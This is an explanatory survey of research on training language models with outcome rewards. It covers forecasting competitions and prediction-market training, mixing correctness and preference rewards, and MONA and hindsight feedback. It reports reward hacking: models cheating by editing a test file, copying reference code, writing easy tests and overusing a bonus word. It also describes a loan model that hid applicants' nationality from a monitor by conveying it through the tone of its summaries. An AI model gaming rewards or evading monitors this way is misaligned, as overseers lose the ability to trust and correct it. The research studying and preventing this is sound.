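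Suppose 11 people compete for a prize by forecasting five unrelated events, and all of them correctly believe that each event has a 60% chance. If everyone forecasts 60%, they all tie, and each has a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of winning the prize in a draw. If one of them forecasts 90% every time instead, their average score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33, but they beat all ten rivals if at least four of the events happen. The chance of that is 34%, so exaggerating nearly quadruples their chance of winning.

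In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler found that forecasters who also care about beating a rival should usually push their probabilities towards 0 or 100%. To remedy this, they proposed dividing the reward according to the scores, so that nobody needs to come first.

Organisers often prefer a single prize because it attracts more interest than many small payments. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski and colleagues (2021) designed a contest that keeps the single prize but removes the incentive to exaggerate forecasts. The contest holds a lottery for each event, with better chances for forecasters with better scores, and the forecaster who wins the most lotteries gets the prize. With two forecasters, the one with the better Brier score has a 50% chance of winning the lottery plus half the difference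 between their scores.

In one example, an event has a 60% chance of happening, an honest forecaster says 60%, and a rival says 90%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.01 (lower is better), and the honest forecaster has a 42.5% chance of winning the lottery. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.81, and the chance is 72.5%. Overall, the honest forecaster wins 54.5% of the time. In an ordinary contest on one event, the rival would win 60% of the time.

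The lotteries add luck, which entrants may find hard to accept. But with enough unrelated events, the best forecaster is almost certain to win.

### Training on prediction-market questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model received each question with news headlines from before a chosen date and output a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. In a second experiment, the researchers added about 100,000 questions generated by a program.

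They tested the models on 1,265 later questions. To measure calibration, they sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by predicted probability and compared the average forecast in each group with the share of events that happened. The two trained models in the table learned from the larger set of questions, with different training algorithms.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
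|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax model was significantly more accurate than o1, a much larger model that was among the best at the time of the test. Averaging seven forecasts probably helped the ReMax model. The other trained model's lead over o1 was almost as large but not statistically significant. The clearest gain from the training was in calibration, which was much better in both models than in o1.

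Neither model forecast nearly as well as the market, but their forecasts still seemed to contain some information that its prices didn't. In a simulation, the researchers had the ReMax model buy one share on every question, adding a cent to each price for costs. It spent $433 and made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all the profit came from questions on which the market price was between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, the model did no better than chance against it.

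### A contest inside the training algorithm

The standard group-relative algorithm, which DeepSeek used for mathematics, made the forecasts too extreme. About 39% were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. When the model was asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it reasoned that this was very unlikely and answered 0%.

Turtel and colleagues attribute this to the step that divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. Suppose the true chance is 90% and the model gives two answers, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% answer scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 90% answer scores better by 0.19. On average, the 90% answer is therefore ahead by 0.01. But with only two answers, the division gives +1 to the better one and −1 to the worse, however small the gap between them. The 100% answer then gets +1 nine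 times out of ten and averages +0.8.

Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-sentence. The researchers then added penalties for gibberish, switching languages and missing explanations, which made these faults rarer. They needed the penalty for missing explanations because the Brier score, like the basic reward in mathematics, does not measure the reasoning.

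### How many questions it takes

One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. When the true chance is 60%, a model that forecasts 90% will, 60% of the time, get a better score than one that correctly forecasts 60%. It takes about 43 such questions for the accurate model's expected lead to reach twice the margin that chance typically produces, and about 1,500 if the other model forecasts 65%. One year's results gave investors little evidence of an analyst's skill for much the same reason.

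*we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is a solved problem. Language models already learn from text in which the next word is sometimes a typing error. Developers make smaller changes to the model as training continues, so that random errors average out. The argument is sound for random noise, but averaging can't remove a consistent bias such as the one the division introduced, and training still needs a very large supply of questions.

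News articles can provide forecasting questions with known outcomes. A program reads an article, writes a question that the article answers, and gives the model only information from before the event. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in *Future-as-Label* to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on outcomes, without human labels. The model's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. It also beat a Qwen model seven times its size, both on generated questions and on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

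But training on more questions doesn't always make a model a better forecaster. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions generated from daily news made models worse at forecasting, while training on carefully selected questions made them better. The questions were open-ended, so a model might have to name the next head of a central bank instead of giving a probability for one candidate.

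More recently, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small Qwen model to gather its own evidence before forecasting by searching the web, reading pages and consulting financial data. They used more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. On 265 test questions, the model scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The low cost is a more convincing result than the accuracy, because the difference between the scores is tiny and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 on the usual Brier scale, slightly better than either model.

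The forecasting company Mantic reports a similar saving in a comparison with a much stronger model. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), Mantic's trained model was about as accurate on 200 questions as Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, at one-fifteenth of the cost per forecast. So far, training on outcomes has mainly allowed small models to match larger ones not known to have been trained for forecasting.

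### Keeping the answer out

Training on unresolved questions could mean waiting a year for each reward, so most of these experiments use questions whose answers are already known to the researchers but must be hidden from the model. If the model learned from text written after the event, or if a search returns a later article, it can earn a perfect score by recalling or looking up the answer instead of forecasting it.

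The selection of questions can also leak answers, in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose a website asks in June whether a minister will resign by December, and a researcher collects all the resolved questions in August. The dataset will include this question only if the minister has already resigned, so a model can learn that questions with distant deadlines usually end in "yes". To prevent this, Turtel and colleagues tested their models only on questions originally due to close before they collected the data. They also used only test questions dated after the last training outcome, and had OpenAI's o3 check for headlines that gave away the answer. They trained the model on each question only once, because on a second pass it would have remembered the outcome.

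*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier version of *Curating the Future*, used fixed monthly collections of news instead of a live search engine, which makes it easier to control what the model can read. Afifi and colleagues had to filter searches and web pages in several stages, because any tool that helps a model find evidence can also reveal the answer.

The surest protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains models on a continuous supply of new questions and delays the reward until the results are in. In its survey of earlier work, *FutureWorld* mentions another live system, from UniPat AI, that rewards the forecasting process according to written criteria, so the reward doesn't depend directly on whether the forecast came true.

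### Which questions get asked

Training favours questions that resolve soon. In the data for *AlphaBet* (2026), another system for training forecasting agents, the median training forecast was for only eight days ahead. The 3,965 training forecasts covered just 1,028 events, because the model forecast many events on several dates. Forecasts for the same event are all scored against one outcome, which depends partly on luck, so the model learns less from them than it would from 3,965 separate events.

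Long-range questions are difficult to add. A forecast for 2036 can't be scored until 2036, and a modern model can't be tested fairly on the events of 2016 because its training data covers them. A model may therefore become good at predicting the next week without anyone knowing whether it has improved at predicting the next decade.

Questions must also have an answer that nobody can dispute. It is easy to settle whether Trump says "Ukraine" 20 times, but few people need to know. Mantic estimates that the major prediction markets have only about 1,000 interesting questions on world affairs, excluding sports, cryptocurrency and bets on what someone will say. A question such as whether a government's economic policy will succeed is more useful, but somebody has to decide what counts as success. If they choose 2% growth, for example, the model learns only to predict whether growth will reach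 2%.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the Cup before. AI systems already held five of the top ten places in the 20 August standings, which de Neufville (2026) published in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that competes in the Cup.

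Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that luck has a large effect on who wins, because the Cup has only about fifty questions. A company that enters for publicity may gain more from one first place than from several good results, so it has some reason to exaggerate its forecasts. The standings alone can't show whether any company did.

Comparing teams gives steadier evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

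This doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good, and the best people may still be ahead. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The choice of bots also matters a lot. A team of all 274 scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July, using a benchmark that also compares AI systems with elite human forecasters. Both kinds of forecaster have done badly at predicting AI itself. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters said in the summer that AI had a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. A single miss proves little,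 since an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

These results should not be credited to training on outcomes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, an earlier post with Mantic, says that the most successful approach in tournaments had been to pair an ordinary model with a system for gathering relevant information. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Some newer entries may use models trained to forecast, but general improvements in AI could explain most of the progress.

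### From forecasts to advice

People can trust advisers without good evidence of their accuracy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, so they couldn't all have been right.

Showing people the results might not be enough to correct this. A single outcome often makes the adviser who exaggerates look better, and most people who ask for advice about a job or an illness will never see a long record of an adviser's results.

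A client may not know what to do even with a reliable probability. A fund manager who hears that a company has a 70% chance of missing its profit target will want to know why, and whether a price cut would change the odds. Analysts answer such questions, but rewarding a model based on its Brier score doesn't teach it to. The model may still learn to reason about causes if that improves its forecasts.

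Decisions usually depend on conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year before Alexander wrote, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

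Conditional forecasts can also mislead decision-makers who read them as causal claims. Alexander gives the example of an election in which a bad economy makes voters turn to the opposition. An opposition victory would then predict a bad economy the next year, even if the new government did nothing to harm it. A model could forecast this correctly without giving voters a reason to choose either party.

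Mantic has used its trained model to make 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each of 50 scenarios, the model forecast the companies' results both if the scenario happens and if it doesn't. These forecasts are much closer to what an analyst's clients ask for than a single earnings figure is. But each scenario will either happen or not, so at least half of the forecasts can never be checked.

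The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe what would have happened otherwise. The experiment could show how much less accurate a model is at predicting the effects of a decision than at predicting events, although the real world is harder to predict than the game.

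## Combining correctness and preference in one training process

A chatbot has to solve equations and write condolence letters, so most developers want it to learn from both checked answers and people's preferences. They can use the two signals one after the other, apply them to different requests, or combine them in the score for a single answer. They can also choose whether raters judge an answer before or after its outcome is known.

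### Adding the two scores

The obvious way to combine the signals is to add them:

reward = correctness + λ × preference

where λ sets how much preference counts. Suppose a plain correct answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for preference, while a polished wrong one scores 0 and 0.9. Their rewards are 1 + 0.2λ and 0.9λ, so the wrong answer wins once λ exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

If preference scores always lie between 0 and 1, any λ below 1 keeps every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. But many reward models have no such limits. In the one that Bhaskar and colleagues used, the scores had a standard deviation of about 13.6 points. With λ at 1, a wrong answer whose preference score was one standard deviation above a correct answer's would get a much higher total score. To prevent this, λ would have to be below about 0.07, and a wrong answer with an even larger preference advantage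 could still score higher.

Developers can avoid this problem by multiplying the scores, which gives the correct answer 0.2 and the wrong one 0. Or they can give correctness strict priority and use preference only to rank equally correct answers, so the polished wrong answer never outranks the correct one.

### One signal after the other

*Tulu 3* (2024), which gave RLVR its name, describes using the two signals in separate stages instead of adding them together. The Allen Institute for AI first trained its Tülu 3 models to imitate example answers, then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on problems that a program could check.

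The researchers also tried skipping the preference stage. The model reached the same level of correctness in the final stage but had to move further from its starting point. Greater drift usually went with lower average scores on other tests, so the preference stage seems to have been useful preparation. However, the comparison leaves out how far the model had already moved during the preference stage.

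They also tried adding a reward model's scores to the correctness reward in the final stage, but the correctness reward alone worked better. The extra scores seemed mainly to add noise.

A model trained in stages can lose in one stage what it learned in the previous one. Tülu 3's final stage did not directly reward answers that people would like, and only the penalty for drift kept the model close to the style it had already learned.

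Bhaskar and colleagues tried the opposite order with OpenThinker2-7B, a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training it against a preference reward model raised its average on four chat and writing tests from 37.4 to 40.5. But a similar Qwen model that received the same preference training without the mathematics training scored 42.4.

### A different reward for each kind of request

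DeepSeek used both signals in the final stage of training R1, but on different requests. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a program checked the answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, while reward models scored the answers to general requests. Good writing therefore did not raise the score of a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on an AI's preferences instead of human votes. It had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers, four times each and in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that the winning and losing answers were similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones. This reward model scored only the final answer, while a separate one for safety also scored the reasoning.

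The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. It had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The table shows R1's scores before and after the whole stage.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
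| SimpleQA (facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The chat scores rose most, and the mathematics and programming scores didn't fall. But language models judge both chat tests, and DeepSeek had prompted V3 for its verdicts in ArenaHard's format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what AI judges score highly. The table also can't separate the effects of the two signals, because the first 1,300 steps used no preference rewards.

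R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on Chinese olympiad problems, but the drop happened before the final training stage. The score fell to 58.0% after DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a small set of readable examples. Later training recovered much of the loss, including 1.5 points in the final stage.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran a small test of different mixes of correctness and preference rewards, which neither DeepSeek's account of R1 nor OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o included. They trained a Llama model for 120 steps on chat requests, on mathematics problems, or on alternating batches of the two. A reward model scored the chat answers, and a program checked the mathematics answers.

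| Training | MATH-500 (mathematics) | WildBench (chat) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.8 | −1.6 | 29.7 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 38.1 | 52.3 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 33.2 | 39.0 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | −1.8 | 28.5 |

Mixed training produced nearly 90% of the possible gain in mathematics and on WildBench, but only about 40% of the gain on AlpacaEval. Since every run had 120 steps, the mixed model received half as much chat training as the chat-only model. The shortfall may therefore come from less chat training rather than from a conflict between the two signals. Training the mixed model for 240 steps would help distinguish these explanations.

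Choosing the reward by type of request works well when a request clearly belongs to one type. But someone who asks for an explanation of a tax rule wants it to be both correct and easy to follow. If a developer treats this as a general request, a persuasive mistake can earn a high score.

### Reasoning before a preference score

In their main experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering helps when the reward is a preference score. They did 40 training runs with Llama and Qwen models, using about 7,500 real user requests for the reinforcement learning. They compared each reasoning model with one trained the same way to answer directly.

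The reasoning models typically scored 3 to 7 points higher on three chat tests. The best of them, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, scored 50.4 on WildBench, compared with 46.2 for GPT-4o. In a blind comparison on 50 requests, human judges preferred a reasoning model's answer to its direct-answering counterpart's 62% of the time. With so few requests, this could be luck, but the AI judges also favored the reasoning models.

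Like DeepSeek, the researchers had the reward model score only the final answer. When it also scored the reasoning, the trained model's average over seven tests fell from 42.1 to 36.4. A reward model trained on what people like to read is evidently bad at evaluating rough reasoning.

Reasoning didn't prevent reward hacking. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added a bonus for any answer containing the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of the reasoning model's answers and 19% of the other model's. By step 100, both were at about 95%.

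The two models also picked up different habits from ordinary training. The direct-answering model added more bullet points. The reasoning model had a larger increase in how often it praised its own answer (22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the direct-answering model) and how often it ended by offering to do more (23 compared with 18). Reasoning may help a model write better answers, but it also seems to help it find less obvious ways to get a high score from the reward model.

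### Strict priority for correct answers

Many tasks have a checkable answer and reasoning that can be better or worse. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, used both signals on such tasks and gave correctness strict priority. Their method ranks a group of answers by correctness and then orders the answers within each category by a second model's score. It turns the ranks into training scores with the formula

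score = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (n − 1)

where n is the number of answers. With eight answers, the scores run from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst, in steps of about 0.57.

The second model is a process reward model, which scores the steps of the reasoning. Pronesti and colleagues treat its score as a preference because such models generally learn from human judgements. This preference is narrower than a user's thumbs-up. The medical version, for example, was designed to judge reasoning against clinical guidelines, so a charming manner should affect its score less.

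The researchers trained Qwen models with seven billion parameters on three tasks and compared G3PO with two simpler methods. One used the standard group formula with correctness alone, and the other ranked answers by the reasoning score alone. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | Correctness only | Reasoning score only | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging flaws in clinical trials | 57.7% | 54.7% | 59.5% |
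| Medical questions | 62.7% | no usable answers | 65.2% |
| Mathematics | 37.4% | 37.1% | 42.1% |

In the first task, an answer counts as correct if it matches the verdict of expert reviewers, so even the outcome signal depends partly on people's judgement. A specialised method that checks intermediate steps did slightly better than G3PO on this task, at 60.8%. G3PO's advantage on medical questions carried over to open-ended answers, which Claude Opus 5 marked against written criteria. G3PO averaged 48.1%, compared with 45.4% for training on correctness alone.

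### What happens when the weights vary

Pronesti and colleagues also tested weighted sums of the same two signals in mathematics. They gave correctness 80%, 50% or 20% of the weight, equivalent to a λ of 0.25, 1 or 4. The table shows which answer would win in the earlier example and the model's average accuracy on seven tests.

| Reward | λ | Winner in the example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
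| Correctness only | 0 | plain correct answer | 37.4% |
| 80% correctness | 0.25 | plain correct answer | 39.5% |
| 50% correctness | 1 | plain correct answer | 37.5% |
| 20% correctness | 4 | polished wrong answer | 36.0% |
| Strict priority | none | plain correct answer | 42.1% |

A small weight on the reasoning score helped, but a large one (λ = 4) made accuracy lower than using no reasoning score. The model trained with λ = 4 still did well on the easiest test.

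The researchers credit G3PO's lead to the strict priority it gives to correctness, but this probably doesn't explain its lead over the 80% mix. If the reasoning scores lie between 0 and 1, a λ of 0.25 also puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, so both methods rank the answers in the same order. The difference of 2.6 points must then come from something else, such as the even spacing of G3PO's scores. It could also be luck, because the researchers ran each mathematics experiment only once.

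The evidence for strict priority is stronger when training lasts three times as long. With an equally weighted sum, the average reasoning score rose from 0.65 to 0.91, while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8% and the answers became 2.4 times as long. Under G3PO, the reasoning score rose less, from 0.64 to 0.77, and accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.6%. The answers still nearly doubled in length, so strict priority limited the damage but did not prevent the model from exploiting the reasoning score.

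One likely reason is that an improving model produces more groups in which every answer is correct. In those groups, the reasoning score alone determines the ranking, and the lower half of the correct answers get negative scores. This may teach the model to reason more clearly, but it also rewards any trick that raises the reasoning score.

### A contest with human examples

A developer may have many examples of good human work but no ratings of it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used such examples in a method called VARL. One model writes answers, while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from the examples. The reward is

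correctness × the discriminator's estimate that a human wrote the answer

A wrong answer always earns 0, and a correct answer earns more if it looks human to the discriminator. The discriminator keeps learning throughout training, so a trick that earns a higher reward at first may soon stop working. Nobody says which answer they prefer, so this is not quite an approval signal. The method relies on people liking work that resembles what other people have produced.

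The first task was to fix faulty Python programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, similar to ordinary RLVR, while making small changes like those in human repairs. The model trained with ordinary RLVR often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. A programmer has to read and maintain the result, so a small repair is usually better than a rewrite that passes the same tests.

The second task was writing stories. A story counted as "correct" if an AI judge preferred it to a human one, so both parts of the reward concerned taste. VARL raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%, according to a different judge. The model trained in the ordinary way on the judge's verdict won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones.

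The third task was an arithmetic puzzle with a deliberate loophole that let the model edit the file used to test its answer. Models trained with ordinary RLVR learned to cheat, while VARL raised the share of puzzles solved honestly from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues also tried the staged approach, first imitating examples and then training on the check, using three strengths of drift penalty. These models cheated more than 96% of the time, compared with 1% for VARL. The drift penalty works on individual words, and a cheating answer can use mostly the same words as an honest one.

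The examples for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, and 10% of them showed cheating. VARL could therefore work with some dishonest examples, as long as most were honest.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them made a large difference in this task. Suppose the discriminator scores honest attempts 0.5 and cheating 0, and the model's honest attempts solve 20% of the puzzles. Adding the scores gives honest attempts an average of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and cheating 1 + 0 = 1. Multiplying them gives honest attempts an average of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and cheating 1 × 0 = 0. In the programming task, adding and multiplying gave similar results, probably because passing the tests and making small changes didn't conflict.

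Training VARL's two competing models can be unstable, and the discriminator may pick up on the wrong features. When given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, which made the length of the model's stories swing widely. The researchers solved this by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead.

### When every answer is wrong

Strict priority can't help when a group contains no correct answer. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time. With a 2% chance, this rises to 85%. Training on correctness alone ignores such a group. Under G3PO, the wrong answer with the best reasoning score gets +2, as much as the best correct answer gets in any other group. If the second score rewards polish, training will reinforce polish on the problems the model can't solve.

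Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning score alone drives training in this case. Groups with some correct answers have a milder version of the problem. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get +2 and +1.43, but the two best wrong answers still get +0.86 and +0.29. Training therefore makes these two wrong answers more likely, even though they score below both correct ones. The standard formula, applied to correctness alone, would give every wrong answer −0.58.

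Reducing λ in a weighted sum doesn't solve the problem either, at least with the standard group formula. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers with preference scores of 0.9 and 0.2. They get +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, as it cancelled the larger penalties in He and colleagues' work on confidence targets. So the preference score has its full effect when every answer is wrong, even if λ is small enough that it hardly matters in groups with some correct answers. Leaving out the division, as He and colleagues did, would keep the effect small.

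VARL avoids the problem because multiplying by zero gives every wrong answer the same reward. Developers could also discard groups in which every answer is wrong. Jia and colleagues trained their writing judge with a rule from a method called DAPO, which removes any problem on which a model's attempts are all right or all wrong. For a mixed reward, it would be better to discard only the all-wrong groups, because when every answer is correct, preference scores can favor the clearest one without rewarding a mistake.

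But discarding failures also discards useful information. One wrong answer may contain nine good steps and one mistake, while another is nonsense. A process reward model that scores the first higher could help the model reach its first correct solution. Whether to use groups with no correct answers therefore depends on whether the second score measures sound reasoning or just an appealing style.

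Better judges would make this less risky. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that AI judges chose the worse of two answers for 14% to 37% of the questions they could solve themselves. The researchers trained a judge to solve each question before comparing the answers, and based half the reward on its solution and half on its verdict. A program checked its solutions to objective questions, and a reward model scored its answers to subjective ones.

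The judge's average accuracy on four tests rose from about 67% to 72.7%. Among questions it could solve, the share it judged wrongly fell by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when the researchers rewarded only the verdict. Checked answers can therefore improve the preference score before a developer uses it to train another model.

### When the checker is wrong

Strict priority also relies on the checker being right. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a good answer with a preference score of 0.9 and accepts a bad one that scores 0.2. Strict priority ranks the bad answer first. A weighted sum ranks the good answer first once λ exceeds 1.43, the same value above which the polished wrong answer ranked first in the earlier example. The best λ therefore depends partly on whether the checker or the preference model makes more mistakes.

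Random mistakes by the checker may do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added errors to the rewards of a Qwen model learning to write programs. With error rates of up to 20%, the model's final performance was within about 1 percentage point of that of a model trained without added errors, and at 30% it was within about 2 points. Given the margins of error, the true losses could be larger, and the researchers warn that the error rate alone doesn't determine how much a model learns.

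*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such experiments are too reassuring, because real checkers usually follow fixed rules and make the same mistake every time. The paper also reports that methods designed to correct for random errors did not significantly improve results when the errors depended on the question. The two papers are compatible, because averaging over many answers removes random errors but not consistent ones.

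*Kevin* (2025) describes a small model that exploited a consistent error in the correctness check while learning to write fast code for graphics chips. In early experiments, the model often copied the slower reference program it was supposed to replace, and the check accepted the copy. The researchers think the model couldn't yet write a correct program of its own, so these copies were often the only answers to earn a reward, and the group formula reinforced them strongly.

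They switched to a more capable model, but it still rewrote only the easy parts and left the important ones to the existing library. They then gave a score of 0 to any answer that used the library's ready-made functions. Strict priority wouldn't have prevented either trick, because the checker had marked those answers as correct. A discriminator might have prevented them, if the human examples it learned from contained original code.

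## Asking for approval before or after the outcome: MONA and hindsight feedback

People can judge advice before or after they learn how it turned out. In January 2025, two groups of researchers proposed opposite choices for training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had an overseer judge how promising each step looked, and nothing that happened later affected that step's reward. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had raters judge advice only after seeing its simulated consequences.

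### Rewarding one step at a time

AI agents often work in steps, such as running a command, reading the result and running another. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it as well as its own. It maximises the average of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count. An early step that makes later rewards easier to earn gets credit for this, even if it works by cheating.

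MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces this sum with

immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can look far ahead when giving approval, although the training algorithm optimizes only the current step's reward. An agent can therefore still learn a long plan if the overseer sees the point of each step. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high reward that none would earn alone.

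In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. This score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose an easy set of tests and a thorough set both score 0.9, and the program passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. With γ at 1, ordinary training gives the easy tests a reward of 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 and the thorough ones 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69. MONA gives both sets 0.09, so it doesn't favor the easy tests.

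The ordinary model learned to write easy tests, such as sets in which every test had the same correct output. Its rewards were high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both models received the same scores for each step, so the difference came from whether training also credited earlier steps with later rewards.

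### The loan task and the camera game

In the second experiment, Gemini rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. In the researchers' synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed the applicant's nationality to English, it mentioned "very little disposable income" instead. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing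 the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The monitor may not have caused the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training.

The third experiment was a simple grid game in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects the box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data from a version with a small neural network. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

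These experiments show that MONA can prevent cheating, but they don't measure how often ordinary training causes it. The researchers designed all three tasks to reward cheating, and the two language tasks had only two steps each. In the programming task, they also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

### Plans that nobody foresees

Farquhar and colleagues argue that optimising distant outcomes can produce plans that people neither foresee nor understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, top players thought Move 37 of the second game was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. Such baffling moves are harmless in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward has a flaw, an equally baffling plan might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw, and an overseer may be unable to tell which. Developers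 usually deal with reward hacking by correcting the reward, but they can't do this if they never notice the hacking.

The idea builds on earlier proposals to supervise a model's process instead of its outcomes. In 2014, Paul Christiano described agents guided by approval. Uesato et al. (2022) and Lightman et al. (2023) studied feedback on each step of a mathematical solution. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), reward models trained on such feedback were better at picking out correct solutions than those trained on final answers. The feedback also helped models avoid reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning.

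Farquhar and colleagues point out that feedback on each step doesn't prevent cheating if training still credits earlier steps with later rewards. A model can then learn steps that look good to the overseer but also help it get a high final score, as the ordinary model did in the loan task.

The approval can't depend on outcomes either. In another version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and judged the summary by the result. The model in training learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, so the decisions again depended on nationality.

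### Judging advice after its consequences

Liang and colleagues started from a different worry, that a chatbot can earn a better rating by making raters too optimistic about an outcome they have to predict because they haven't seen it.

In their main experiment, a language model played a customer choosing among three products, such as televisions, and needing one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Two shops' chatbots could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. After consulting both chatbots, the customer decided what to buy and said which shop had given better service. With immediate feedback, the customer gave this verdict straight after the conversations. With hindsight feedback, a simulator first revealed whether the purchased product had the required feature.

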